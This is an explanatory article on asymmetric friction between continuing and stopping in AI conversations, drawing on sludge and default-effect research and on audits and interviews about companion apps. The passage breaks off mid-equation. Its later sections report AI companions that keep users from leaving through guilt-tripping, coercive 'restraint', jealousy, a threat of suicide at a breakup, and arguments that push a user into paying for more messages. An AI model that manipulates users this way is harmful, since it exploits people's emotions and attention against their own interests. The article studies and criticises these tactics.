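# Asymmetric friction between continuing and stopping in AI agent interactions

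## What friction is, and where a conversation can stop

Asymmetric friction is a difference between how hard it is for a person to stop using something and how hard it is to continue. Behavioural scientists and regulators have mostly studied it in subscriptions, online shops and paperwork. It also arises in conversations with AI assistants, usually because something the assistant says makes it harder to leave.

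When a user writes that it is time to head out, an assistant might wish them a good evening. It might instead reply, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) opens with this second exchange. It is a study of companion apps, which offer an AI character as a friend, partner or confidant.

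After that reply, the user can still close the window as easily as before, but they now have one more message to read, something to wonder about, and perhaps a slight feeling of rudeness if they leave without asking what the thing was. All of this is friction, which is anything that makes an action take more time, steps or attention, or makes it more uncomfortable. Continuing takes only one word ("what?"). The asymmetry is the difference in friction between stopping and continuing. The default, meaning what happens if the person does nothing, is the same in both exchanges, since neither conversation continues unless the user writes again.

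### Sludge and dark patterns

Sludge is friction that makes it harder for people to do what they want, often to the designer's benefit. A UChicago News article on the economist Richard Thaler gives the example of a newspaper that lets readers subscribe with one click but makes them phone during limited hours to cancel. In *Sludge Audits* (2020), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes sludge as "excessive or unjustified frictions", which can take people's time or money and frustrate or humiliate them.

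Whether a plea to stay when a user says goodbye counts as sludge depends on the definition. *What is sludge?* (Newall, 2022) compares several. Sunstein's examples are mostly queues, forms and journeys. Thaler uses the word more loosely, for a Ponzi scheme among other things. Stuart Mills counts social pressure and unpleasant emotion as frictions too, so a graphic warning on a cigarette packet is friction against smoking. Newall prefers a broad definition that includes any technique that leaves people worse off by their own judgement. The broad definitions seem more useful for chat assistants, because an extra sentence takes only two seconds to read and its burden is mostly discomfort or unsatisfied curiosity.

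A dark pattern is a design that steers users towards the provider's interest and against their own. Definitions differ on whether intent is required. *DECEPTICON* (2025), a study of how dark patterns mislead AI agents that browse the web, makes the intent to deceive or manipulate central, which excludes merely clumsy design. The European Union's Digital Services Act, the starting point for *Regulating Dark Patterns* (2023), instead covers practices that distort people's choices "either on purpose or in effect". The California Privacy Protection Agency's advisory to businesses, *Avoiding Dark Patterns* (2024), states that "Dark patterns are about effect, not intent."

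The choice between a definition by intent and one by effect matters more for language models than it did for websites. Someone has to design a hidden cancel button, but a model can produce a plea at a goodbye without anyone having written it, perhaps as a by-product of training. If the definition requires intent, a critic has to show that someone at the company wanted the plea. If it requires only an effect, the critic has to show what the plea does to users, which outsiders can test without the company's records.

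The word "asymmetric" is also hard to apply to a conversation. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), which reports a crawl of about 11,000 shopping websites, calls a design asymmetric if it puts unequal weights or burdens on the available choices. The standard example is a prominent button for accepting cookies, with the opt-out on another page. A footnote limits the test to explicit choices in the interface, and a chat box has hardly any of those because the user's choices are the messages they might send.

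The Californian test applies more easily to conversations. Under it, the path to "no" must not be longer, harder or slower than the path to "yes". The rule covers only privacy choices, but one of its examples could also occur in a chat, where a prompt that offers "yes" and "ask me later" is not symmetrical. A user who turns down a suggestion and sees it again three messages later is in much the same position.

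### Three places to stop

A conversation with an assistant can stop at an exit, a refusal or a session ending.

An exit is when the user leaves, either by simply closing the app or after giving an exit signal, which is a message or action that shows they want to go. A refusal is when the user declines an offer or the assistant declines a request. Friction at a refusal can be a demand for reasons or the same offer in new words. A session ending occurs when the task is done, time runs out or the assistant closes the chat. The typical friction at a finished task is a trailing offer, which is a suggestion or question that the assistant adds after answering the request. A trailing offer that withholds something to arouse curiosity is a teaser.

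Most of the research on exits concerns users who say goodbye, but most people leave without doing so. De Freitas and colleagues searched three sets of conversations for 60 common farewell expressions, including abbreviations such as "gtg" and "ttyl". They found one in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a well-being companion, and 11.8% of 2,198 conversations from an earlier study of loneliness. An assistant that responds to farewells by pleading with users to stay therefore has no opportunity to do this with most people.

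The share of conversations containing a goodbye rose with the number of messages and passed half in the longest ones. De Freitas and colleagues take this to mean that more involved users are more likely to announce that they are leaving. That is plausible, but they searched each conversation in full, so longer ones also had more places for a match. If they are right, a plea to stay can reach users in only a minority of departures, but it can reach a large share of heavy users.

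### What happens if nobody acts

How friction works depends on which way the default points, and the three kinds of product differ in this.

A subscription continues by default, so a customer who does nothing keeps paying. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) calls a sales term a "negative option" if it lets the seller treat a customer's silence as acceptance. The FTC's *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026), a notice that seeks comments on new regulation, lists automatic renewals and free trials that turn into paid plans among the main forms. People tend to stay with a default, so a seller can keep customers just by making it tedious to cancel.

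A chat ends when the user stops typing, even if nobody closes it, because the assistant ordinarily writes only in reply. The provider therefore can't rely on inertia to keep the user there. Apart from notifications and the design of the screen, only what the assistant has just written can prompt the user to send another message, so the friction against stopping has to come from its words.

A task agent, a model that carries out a job over many steps, keeps running by default. OpenAI's developer guide *Running agents* describes a loop in which the surrounding program calls the model and inspects the output. If the output includes a tool call, such as a file search or a command, the program runs the tool and calls the model again, repeating until it reaches a stopping point. GitHub's documentation for its own coding agent calls the program "purely mechanical" and says the model determines when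 to stop. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, likewise tells developers that without limits the loop runs until Claude finishes on its own, and warns that open-ended requests can run long.

For the person who started it, an agent run therefore resembles a subscription. If they do nothing, it keeps taking steps and spending money. To stop it, they have to notice that it is running, decide whether it is still worthwhile, and interrupt it. Unlike a subscription, it normally finishes by itself. Developers can cap the number of turns or the budget in advance, which moves the effort of stopping to the start, but a cap is crude. In Anthropic's example, an agent repairs a failing program in four turns, and a limit of two would have stopped it before it edited anything.

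### Why words can hold people

The way people end conversations with each other partly explains why a sentence on a screen can delay someone. In *Opening up Closings* (1973), Schegloff and Sacks used recordings of everyday talk, many of them telephone calls, to study how conversations end. They founded much of conversation analysis, the close study of how people organise talk. They start from the rule that whenever one speaker finishes, another may begin. By itself, this rule produces an endless string of turns, so speakers have to arrive together at a point where one of them finishes, the other says nothing, and neither takes the silence as a failure to reply.

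Simply stopping does not achieve this. While the rule is in force, the person who stops is failing to answer, and the other hears anger, brusqueness or pique. People usually solve this by exchanging goodbyes. The first speaker proposes to close, and the second shows that they have understood and agree. One person cannot do both, so an unreturned goodbye feels unfinished.

Before saying goodbye, one speaker usually says "OK" or "we-ell", which passes up a turn and lets the other raise anything not yet mentioned. Speakers can still reopen the conversation at any point after that, but they treat the closing as the wrong place for new topics, and they mark any they raise there with phrases such as "by the way". "Before you go" seems to serve the same purpose. It is familiar and polite, and a person who hears it expects something worth a short delay.

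According to Schegloff and Sacks, "I gotta go" can interrupt a topic and does not invite a new one, so it discourages further talk better than "OK" does. A user who types "gtg" is using about the firmest polite exit in English. An assistant that answers with a new topic overrides a signal that most speakers would respect.

How far this carries over to machines is uncertain. Schegloff and Sacks excluded people in a "continuing state of incipient talk", such as a family in a living room or colleagues who share an office. Such people can fall silent and start talking again without a farewell. A chat thread that someone uses on and off all day may be more like the shared office than the telephone call, which would fit the large number of chats that end without a goodbye.

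In at least one recorded case, the old habits held. *Everything Counts* (2025), a study of how people talk to voice agents, analyses a visitor's conversation with a Pepper robot in France in 2022. The visitor says goodbye and wishes the robot a good day. The robot asks, "do you have to leave?" He apologises and explains that he must go, then copies the robot's raised fist as a sort of salute, and the two exchange farewells again. When the robot repeats its question, he answers loudly, "YES YES", and says goodbye once more. The robot greets him with "hello". He and his companion then give up on it and walk out, talking to each other.

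One visitor, who knew that researchers were recording him, is little evidence of how common such behaviour is, but the case helps show what can cause it. The robot dated from before large language models were in wide use. It ran on simple hand-written rules and had no memory of having already said goodbye. *Everything Counts* treats the robot's first question as well placed, since the visitor had left abruptly and without giving a reason. Behaviour that would have been courteous between people became friction through repetition, and nothing in the recording suggests that anyone had planned it.

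### Where the words come from, and what companies measure

Today's assistants do not follow scripts of that kind. Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, which includes many farewells, some of them reluctant. They then train it on human feedback. People rate or compare replies, and training makes replies like the preferred ones more likely. Since people cannot rate millions of replies, developers often train a second model, the reward model, to score replies as the raters would, and use its scores to train the first model or select from its outputs. The provider adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's messages, which can assign the model a character. The provider may also run an A/B test, giving different versions to randomly chosen groups of users and comparing how the groups behave.

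A "before you go" could enter at any of these stages, and readers can't tell which from the reply alone. The last stage deserves particular attention because someone has to choose what to compare. Engagement is how much people use a product in a given period, measured in messages, minutes or sessions. Retention is the share of users who come back after a given number of days. A product can have high engagement and low retention. De Freitas and colleagues note that many companion apps have session lengths that rival those of gaming platforms but lose users at a high rate in the long run.

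Neither message count nor retention measures usefulness. Someone who asks how long to roast a chicken, gets the right answer and leaves has had an excellent session of two messages. Ending the answer with a teaser about the one mistake that ruins most roasts would double the count but probably wouldn't improve the meal. It might make the person more likely to return, or it might irritate them into using something else. Retention looks like the safer measure, though people also come back out of habit or guilt.

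### When friction at the exit is justified

Making it easy to leave does not always serve the user. Suppose someone writes that they cannot go on, and then says goodbye. An assistant that answers "take care" makes it as easy as possible to leave when the person may be in danger. Asking whether the person is safe, or giving a crisis line number, is friction by any definition, but few people would want it removed. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier work in which a small percentage of companion-app users disclosed mental health crises and the chatbots often responded inadequately, sometimes in ways that could do harm.

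Writers on sludge recognize that friction can help people. Newall notes that Sunstein's book on sludge devotes a chapter to helpful friction, which can, for instance, slow down an impulsive act. Thaler had earlier studied Christmas clubs, savings accounts that pay no interest and lock the money away until Christmas, which help people who would otherwise spend it. An AI agent's warning that stopping now will leave a file half edited would also be helpful friction.

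These frictions differ from the companion's "one more thing" in whose interest the delay serves, which is not always clear from the wording. "Are you sure you want to go?" is reasonable after a message about suicide but manipulative after a chat about films. Anyone who counts delays at the exit therefore has to read what the user wrote before the goodbye as well as what the assistant wrote after it.

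## Studies of defaults and cancellation in people

Defaults can have very large effects on pensions, donor registers and subscriptions, where the default applies to anyone who does nothing. How much these effects carry over to a chat depends on what causes them, because only some of the causes exist in a conversation.

### Pensions and organ donors

Until April 1998, employees at a large American health care and insurance company had to sign up for its 401(k), a pension plan that takes contributions from pay, and choose a contribution rate and funds. The company then began enrolling all new employees at 3% of pay, in a low-risk money market fund, unless they opted out. Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, compared employees hired in the year before the change with those hired in the year after, when both groups had 3 to 15 months of service. Participation was 37% in the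 earlier group and 86% in the later one.

The company did not assign employees to these groups at random, and it had also dropped a one-year waiting period on the same day. Madrian and Shea therefore compared two groups of employees who had to sign up for themselves, only one of which had faced the full wait. Participation was about 49% in both, so the waiting period probably explains very little.

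The default also affected how people saved. Of the new employees, 61% had exactly the package the company had picked, which only 1% of earlier employees had chosen. Madrian and Shea estimate that about 12% of the new employees would have joined anyway at some other rate but stayed at 3%. The default brought in people who would not have joined, but it also kept some others at a lower rate than they would have chosen. In a passage of the 2001 journal version quoted in Econlib's *nudge and stuck* (2011), Madrian and Shea mention simulations in which automatic enrolment may lower total savings within a few years.

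The best-known example is organ donation. In 2003 the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state. The share who agreed to be donors was 42% when the state's default was not to donate, 82% when the default was to donate, and 79% when there was no default. Participants could change their status with one click.

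Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries. In the four where people had to register as donors, between 4% and 28% counted as donors, against 86% to nearly 100% in those that presumed consent. The higher figures include everyone who had not objected, even people who had never considered the matter. The effect on actual donations was much smaller. After adjusting for religion, education and transplant infrastructure, Johnson and Goldstein estimated 16.4 donors per million people under presumed consent and 14.1 without it, a rise of about 16%. Donations also depend on families, who can object, and on hospitals' capacity to use the organs. *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019), a later review, also treats presumed consent as one factor among many.

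The gap between registration and donation shows that a measure that counts inaction as a choice can change a lot while the outcome that matters changes much less. Engagement measures can mislead in the same way. A subscription's retention figure, for example, includes customers who have forgotten they are paying.

### The average effect, and the dispute about it

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, pooled 58 datasets with 73,675 participants, all comparing opt-out and opt-in versions of a choice. The average effect was a Cohen's d of 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), meaning that the averages of the two groups differed by 0.68 standard deviations. For yes-or-no choices, that came to a difference of about 27 percentage points.

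The effects varied widely. Forty-six datasets showed a significant effect in the expected direction, ten showed no significant effect, and two showed a significant effect in the reverse direction. Sampling error accounted for only about 2% of the variation. Defaults had larger effects on consumer purchases and perhaps smaller ones on environmental choices, but these differences left most of the variation unexplained. The average is therefore a poor predictor of the effect of any particular new default.

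Publication bias can also inflate averages like this, because studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. Jachimowicz and colleagues found no sign of such inflation in their average. If anything, their checks suggested that studies with large effects were missing, though they warn that such checks are unreliable when results vary this much.

The evidence for nudges in general is weaker. A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing options or greatly changing incentives, and defaults are one kind. Mertens and colleagues (2022) pooled 447 effects of nudges and reported an average d of 0.43. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data with a method that estimates how selectively results were published, and the average fell to 0.04. For nudges that alter the structure of a choice, which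 include defaults, the average fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with an interval from zero to 0.43, and Maier and colleagues call the evidence for this group undecided. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, also found an adjusted average of about zero.

Critics of these corrections argue that the averages mean very little, adjusted or not. In *Meaningless Means #1*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022) looked at the extreme cases in the data. The largest effect on food choices, a d of 3.08, came from a cafeteria where customers ate more pasta because the staff had served them more. The smallest came from moving vegetarian dishes to their own section of a menu. Averaging the two does not help anyone plan a third intervention. Simmons and colleagues also suggest that publication bias could work in the opposite direction for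 defaults, because researchers may not bother to test an effect that everybody expects.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that the corrections assume true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. About 91% of the published estimates are positive, so if the curve is centred near zero, this assumption implies a large number of unpublished negative effects. A lopsided distribution, with many tiny positive effects and a few large ones, would produce much the same published record, so the data alone can't distinguish between the two.

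Trials by government nudge units avoid part of this problem, because researchers can obtain all of a unit's trials, including those that failed. *RCTs to scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared 126 such trials, covering 23 million people, with trials from academic journals. The average effect was 1.4 percentage points in the units' trials and 8.7 in the journal trials. Selective publication, made worse by small samples, explained about 70% of the gap.

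The debate continues. *Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025) summarises a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses that found an average effect indistinguishable from zero after correction. *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about climate interventions.

The case for a real effect is still strong for defaults. Publication bias might explain why a striking result reached a journal, but it cannot explain the difference between 37% and 86% in one company's payroll records. It is a much bigger worry for studies of small wording changes, which make up most of what an assistant does when a user says goodbye.

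Evidence on harmful friction is even scarcer. Luo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, collected 184 field trials and found that adding friction had about as large an effect as removing it. Nearly all the trials tested interventions meant to help people. They found only one published trial of harmful friction, and its effect was close to zero (d = 0.02).

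### Why people stay with a default

Researchers usually propose three causes, which can operate together: effort, implied endorsement and loss aversion.

Staying with a default takes no effort, while changing it may require a form, a phone call or simply some thought. In the pension data, the share of automatically enrolled participants with the default package fell from 92% to 57% over 15 months, as one would expect if people were putting off a tedious decision. *The Limits of Defaults* reports four experiments and a meta-analysis. Defaults had a clear advantage when people had to decide quickly and little or none when they had more time.

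Physical effort can't fully explain the effect of defaults, since Johnson and Goldstein's participants needed only one click to change their answer. But thinking about one's own death also takes effort, and a default lets people avoid it. When Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders rate how much each default relied on ease, the ratings did not predict the size of the effect. They caution against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the studies rarely varied the effort of opting out. Governments and companies vary it considerably. Chile, for example, once replaced a tick-box for refusing organ donation with a notarised statement.

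People can also take a default as a recommendation. Madrian and Shea tested this with employees who had joined the company before it introduced automatic enrollment. The company never enrolled these employees automatically, so they had to choose their own funds. Those who signed up for the plan after the change were much more likely to put everything in the money market fund, the new default, than those who had signed up before it. Madrian and Shea conclude that some employees took the new default as advice. Those who signed up later may also have been more cautious, but inertia can't explain their choice because they had no default to stick with.

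In the meta-analysis, defaults that the coders rated as stronger endorsements had larger effects. Jachimowicz and colleagues also cite an experiment in which defaults worked less well when people distrusted whoever had set them.

Loss aversion is the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. Someone already enrolled in a pension may see opting out as losing savings, while someone outside it may see joining as losing pay. In the pension data, participation was higher under automatic enrolment than among long-serving employees who had had years to sign up themselves. This supports loss aversion, because if procrastination alone had kept people out under the old system, the long-serving employees should have caught up. In the meta-analysis, defaults that people were likely to see as the status quo had larger effects, but this result was no longer statistically significant in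 a stricter analysis.

Of the three, endorsement has the cleanest evidence. Effort almost certainly matters, but the experiments have tested it badly.

### Making it hard to say no, and hard to leave

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, tested more directly how the effort of refusing affects people's choices. They gave 1,963 Americans a survey about privacy and then told them that, based on their answers, they would be signed up for an identity-protection plan that was free at first and then billed monthly. The control group could accept or decline. A second group saw mild dark patterns. The screen recommended accepting and offered only "other options" as the alternative, and anyone who still declined had to choose a reason from a rather insulting list. In the aggressive version, people who continued to decline also had to sit through screens about identity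 theft, each with a countdown, and then answer a confusingly worded confirmation question.

Acceptance was 11% in the control group, 26% with the mild patterns and 42% with the aggressive ones. The price, either $8.99 or $38.99 a month, made little difference. The aggressive patterns made people angry, but the mild ones caused little resentment, so a company that tracked only complaints would probably miss them.

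The offer was fictitious, so nobody lost money, and participants may have agreed just to finish the survey. But outside the laboratory, too, this kind of friction works by getting people to agree just to be finished. In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested the techniques separately. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction were especially effective, while messages urging people to act now were not.

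*Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2023) used payment-card records to study ten popular subscription services. When a bank replaces a customer's card, the old number stops working, and the subscription ends unless the customer enters the new one. For that month, the default switches from staying to leaving. Cancellations jumped when cards were replaced, which suggests that many customers had been paying, without any persuasion to stay, for something they no longer wanted enough to renew.

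Einav and colleagues estimate that inattention raised sellers' revenue by between 14% and more than 200%, depending on the service, compared with what fully attentive customers would have paid. Some people who lapsed may have wanted the service but not got round to typing in a card number, in which case the friction worked against the seller.

Amazon's Prime membership is the best-documented case of friction in cancelling. The FTC sued in June 2023, alleging that customers could join with one or two clicks, sometimes without realising it, but to leave had to find the cancellation path and then get through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. Along the way, Amazon reminded them of their benefits and offered them other plans. According to the complaint, Amazon called the process "Iliad" internally, after Homer's long epic about the Trojan War. Amazon had simplified the process shortly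 before the FTC sued.

In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion in refunds, and to provide an easy way to cancel. It did not admit wrongdoing. The click counts come from the plaintiff, but anyone could have checked them against the screens. They do not show how many people stayed subscribed because of those screens.

The FTC had also tried to set a general standard with its October 2024 "click to cancel" rule, which would have required sellers to make cancelling at least as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in July 2025, days before most of it was due to take effect, because the agency had skipped a required analysis of the rule's economic impact. The FTC's 2026 notice restarts the process by asking for comments, but no such federal rule is in force. An older statute, on which the Amazon case rested, still requires online sellers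 to offer a simple way to stop recurring charges.

### The sludge audit

Sunstein proposed the sludge audit, which organisations can use to find such frictions in their own processes. The auditor carries out a task as an ordinary customer would and records every step, the time it takes and the information the customer has to supply. To measure an asymmetry, the auditor does the same for the opposite task and compares the two records. For Prime, the comparison would be six clicks to leave and one or two to join, according to the FTC. The auditor then asks what each extra step is for. A password check before closing a bank account protects the customer, while a third reminder of the account's benefits probably doesn't.

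The number of clicks is a crude measure of friction, because a trick question adds only one click but can hinder cancellation more than several straightforward screens. Time is a better measure, but it doesn't capture embarrassment or confusion, so an audit also needs someone to read the screens.

A chat needs different units, because the user can always close the window with one click. An auditor could count how many times a user has to say goodbye before the assistant just says goodbye back, how much text the assistant writes after the first goodbye, and how many questions or requests for reasons that text contains. The auditor could then compare these counts with what the user must do to continue, which is usually to type a word or two.

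### What should carry over to assistants

The default effect mostly does not carry over to chats, because a chat ends when the user does nothing. The average effect of 0.68 therefore cannot be used to predict the effect of a plea to stay when a user says goodbye. Such a plea would probably delay the user's exit by a few messages, since after each reply the user can again end the conversation by doing nothing.

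The role of effort carries over in part to chats, where the effort is mostly mental and social. If Luguri and Strahilevitz's results hold in conversation, repeated requests and demands for a reason should keep more people than a single plea, but also cause more anger. A mild version of these tactics might keep fewer people but draw hardly any complaints. Experiments with people who have just said goodbye to a chatbot can test both predictions.

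Implied endorsement may carry over best to AI assistants. An assistant that offers to turn an answer into a table appears to be recommending one, and the user has just been relying on its advice. People will probably accept such offers more often when they trust the assistant, and less often when they suspect that the company wants more messages. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, concludes that susceptibility to a nudge depends on whether the person already wanted the option. If that holds here, a suggestion will prolong more conversations when the user has finished a task and has no firm plan than when the user has decided to go and typed "gtg".

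Loss aversion is harder to apply here, since a user who is leaving usually has nothing to give up. A teaser may create a sense of loss by making the user feel they are about to miss a useful fact. This is a guess, and the pension and donor studies offer little support for it.

The evidence on subscriptions applies more directly to task agents, which keep running by default. It suggests that people will leave agents running after the work is no longer worth its cost. If an agent paused at intervals and continued only when the user agreed, the pause would act like a replaced payment card, and people would probably let many more runs end.

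## How companion apps respond when users try to leave

After a user says goodbye, a companion app can keep them only through what it writes next. De Freitas and colleagues studied these messages by having a program say goodbye to six apps 1,200 times. Interviews and chat logs from 2026 cover what a short test with invented users can't, such as the end of a months-long relationship.

### How often users say goodbye

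De Freitas and colleagues first checked whether users say goodbye before leaving. In the three sets of conversations described earlier, the share with a farewell ranged from 11.5% for Flourish to 23.2% for Cleverbot, and was 12.8% for all three sets pooled. In their closing discussion they describe this as nearly a quarter of users, but only the Cleverbot figure is that high, and it comes from just two days of conversations. The percentages are also of conversations, not users.

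The third set came from a loneliness study in which 314 people talked to a companion built on GPT-4 for 15 minutes a day over a week. The share of conversations with a goodbye levelled off as conversations got longer. De Freitas and colleagues attribute this to the time limit, which left few very long conversations to observe.

Flourish is the only app in both this count and the audit that followed. How often people say goodbye on the other five audited apps is unknown.

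### An audit of six apps

The audit covered PolyBuzz, Talkie, Character.ai and Chai, where users choose among many characters, and Replika and Flourish, which each offer a single companion. Flourish is a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose besides profit. De Freitas and colleagues included it as a contrast and expected it not to try to keep users from leaving.

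OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user, with instructions to chat briefly and naturally and to ask follow-up questions. After four exchanges, the program sent a farewell picked at random from a list, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the app's reply. Each conversation started afresh so that the app could not draw on earlier ones, which on Replika meant using a new profile every time. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked at random from the popular characters on the screen. They reached Chai and Flourish through an API, an interface between programs.

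Two authors then read the replies, drew up six categories of manipulation and sorted the replies into them. They agreed almost perfectly and counted only the replies on which they agreed.

| Tactic | What the reply does | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving hurts the companion | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21.1% |
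| Emotional pressure to respond | Presses the user for an answer | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 19.8% |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something the user will miss | An offer to show a selfie taken that day | 15.5% |
| Physical or coercive restraint | Describes holding the user back or refusing permission to go | "Grabs you by the arm before you can leave" | 13.4% |
| Ignoring the intent to exit | Carries on as if there had been no goodbye | A reply that simply continues the chat | 3.2% |

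The shares add up to about 107% because some replies used more than one tactic. The mildest tactic is also the most common. Restraint, the most alarming, appeared in 50 of the 1,000 replies from the five apps other than Flourish.

Manipulative replies made up 59% of replies at PolyBuzz, 57% at Talkie, 31% at Replika, 26.5% at Character.ai and 13.5% at Chai. Flourish produced none. With 200 replies per app, chance could explain the gap between PolyBuzz and Talkie, or between Replika and Character.ai, but not the gap between those two pairs. Flourish's result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%.

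De Freitas and colleagues report a headline average of 37.4%, or 374 of the 1,000 replies from the five apps other than Flourish. Over all 1,200 replies, the figure is 31.2%. The abstract of their October 2025 version gives 43%, which matches neither calculation. By August 2026, the summary for a talk (HBS AI Institute, *The Prompt*, 2026) gave the figure as "over one-third", which is consistent with 37.4%. All these averages weight each app equally, regardless of how many people use it.

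If people say goodbye to the five apps about as often as they did in the earlier data, combining the two counts suggests that roughly 4% to 9% of conversations would contain a manipulative reply to a goodbye. In the longest conversations, more than half of which include a goodbye, the share would be nearly one in five. Both estimates assume that the apps respond to long-standing users much as they did to GPT-4o after four exchanges, which the audit did not test.

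### How far the audit can be trusted

The abstract describes the 1,200 goodbyes as real, but only the apps' replies were. GPT-4o played the users, and the farewells came from a list. This probably affects the timing of the goodbyes more than their wording. GPT-4o had been asking questions and then, after four exchanges, said it was leaving. Schegloff and Sacks found that people usually lead up to a goodbye with an "OK" or a "well". Someone who skips this step can expect a surprised reply, and "You're leaving already?" is a fair response to such an abrupt exit. The pre-study also suggests that people seldom say goodbye in conversations this short.

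De Freitas and colleagues instead conclude from the short chats that the apps do not need a long relationship to produce pleas, since the pleas appeared after only four exchanges. That seems right, but it leaves open whether pleas become more or less common as a relationship develops. Many users are well past four exchanges. According to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas found in an earlier study that about half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with their companion.

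Recording a single reply also means the audit counts a companion that says "so soon?" and then accepts a second goodbye the same as one that pleads five times, even though the first delays the user by only a few seconds and the second by much more. To measure the asymmetry, the program would have had to keep sending goodbyes until the app stopped objecting.

De Freitas and colleagues classified only the last reply in each conversation, so their results don't show how the same characters talk when the user isn't leaving. A jealous character may be needy in every message, in which case the goodbye did not cause the neediness. They could have checked this by applying their categories to the four earlier replies.

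Calling the replies manipulative is partly a matter of judgement. The high agreement between two authors shows only that they applied their own categories consistently, and a reader could reasonably see some of the premature-exit replies as friendly. In a later experiment, participants rated examples of five of the tactics as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, which gives the label some support.

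The audit records how the apps behaved before 24 May 2025, when De Freitas and colleagues reused its replies in an experiment. The order of the apps may well have changed since.

### People who dated a chatbot

The audit could not show what happens to someone who has known a companion for months. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI between the ages of 18 and 25. They recruited through Reddit, Discord and the Chinese social network RedNote, and by writing to people who had posted about such relationships. Each interview lasted about an hour, and 13 participants also shared screenshots of their chats in response to prompts about key moments, such as a bedtime conversation.

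Six of the 16 people had their relationship with a general assistant rather than a companion app: three with ChatGPT, one with both Claude and Gemini, one with DeepSeek and one with Grok.

Chen and Hiniker group the companions' behavior under three themes. The first, manufacturing intimacy, includes declaring love early, agreeing with everything and claiming to be real. The second, fostering co-dependency, includes expressing need, promising constant availability and endlessly coaxing users to continue. The third, violating boundaries, includes showing jealousy, sending unwanted sexual messages and provoking arguments.

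The coaxing often came at points where a conversation could have ended. The Grok user had said he felt down, and later that his companion's words had helped. The companion asked him to describe the feeling further, or to "stay quiet and let me sweet-talk you for a while". Both options kept the chat going. The California Privacy Protection Agency treats a similar choice, between "yes" and "ask me later", as asymmetrical.

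When one of the ChatGPT users left for school, his companion let him go more gracefully. It told him to enjoy his day and said it wanted to hear all about it that evening. This adds no friction to leaving, and an audit of farewells might well pass it. But it gives the user a reason to come back, so it could raise retention without lengthening the session.

The same user once mentioned that he was tired of studying. His companion replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it when his life got busier or better. He asked why it was worried. He hadn't said he was leaving, but he was now comforting the chatbot about the possibility.

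Some people were trying to leave for good. A woman who had decided to delete Replika after her exams said its farewell "made me second-guess everything". When she logged in several years later for the study, it told her it had missed her. She also recalled telling it that she wanted to go out and talk to people instead. It agreed that this might be good for her, and added that until then she always had it.

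In the most extreme case, a woman dated a character on Character.ai that another user had created. It was based on a book character with a mental illness, but she did not know the book. At first it seemed like a gentleman to her, but later it insulted her and criticised her clothes. When she tried to break up with it, it replied, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." She knew it was not a person, but it frightened her enough that she is now wary of trying another AI relationship.

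A second Character.ai user got jealous messages while she was visiting her boyfriend, including one asking why she was with someone else. A chat normally stops when the user stops writing, which protects the user, but notifications like these arrive anyway.

Only one of the reported cases links this behaviour directly to payment. A woman who used the Chinese app BIMOBIMO said her AI boyfriend blocked her when they argued and that she had to win him back. The extra messages used up her free daily allowance, and she then had to pay for more.

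These accounts show that such things happen on several platforms and to people who have invested a good deal in the relationship, but they can't show how often. Chen and Hiniker acknowledge that some of their participants were unusually heavy users who had already posted about their experiences, and that participants chose which parts of their chats to share. The interviewers also asked directly about conflicts, which helps to uncover bad moments but gives a poor estimate of how common they are.

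Chen and Hiniker go further when they conclude that companions "are designed to hold onto their users". Their evidence was interviews and screenshots, which record behaviour but don't show whether it was designed. The BIMOBIMO case comes closest to evidence of design, because a company has to decide where a paywall goes, but nobody necessarily planned the arguments that led to it.

### Romance and long conversations

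In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analyzed 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people. These people or their families reported that chatbot use had led to psychological harm, and their messages showed signs of delusional thinking. Some believed they had discovered new physics, others that the chatbot was conscious. Where the model was known, it was usually GPT-4o in ChatGPT, so the evidence is mostly about a general assistant that people came to treat as a companion.

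Moore and colleagues defined 28 codes for things that users or chatbots might write, such as an expression of romantic interest or a chatbot's claim to be sentient. They used a Gemini model to apply the codes to every message. Its labels matched human judgement well for these two codes but poorly for some others, such as chatbots' false claims about their abilities.

They then tested whether certain messages predict how much longer a conversation will last. For each code, they fitted this equation to the individual messages:

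log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if the message has the code, 0 if not) + β₂ × (fraction of the conversation completed) + error

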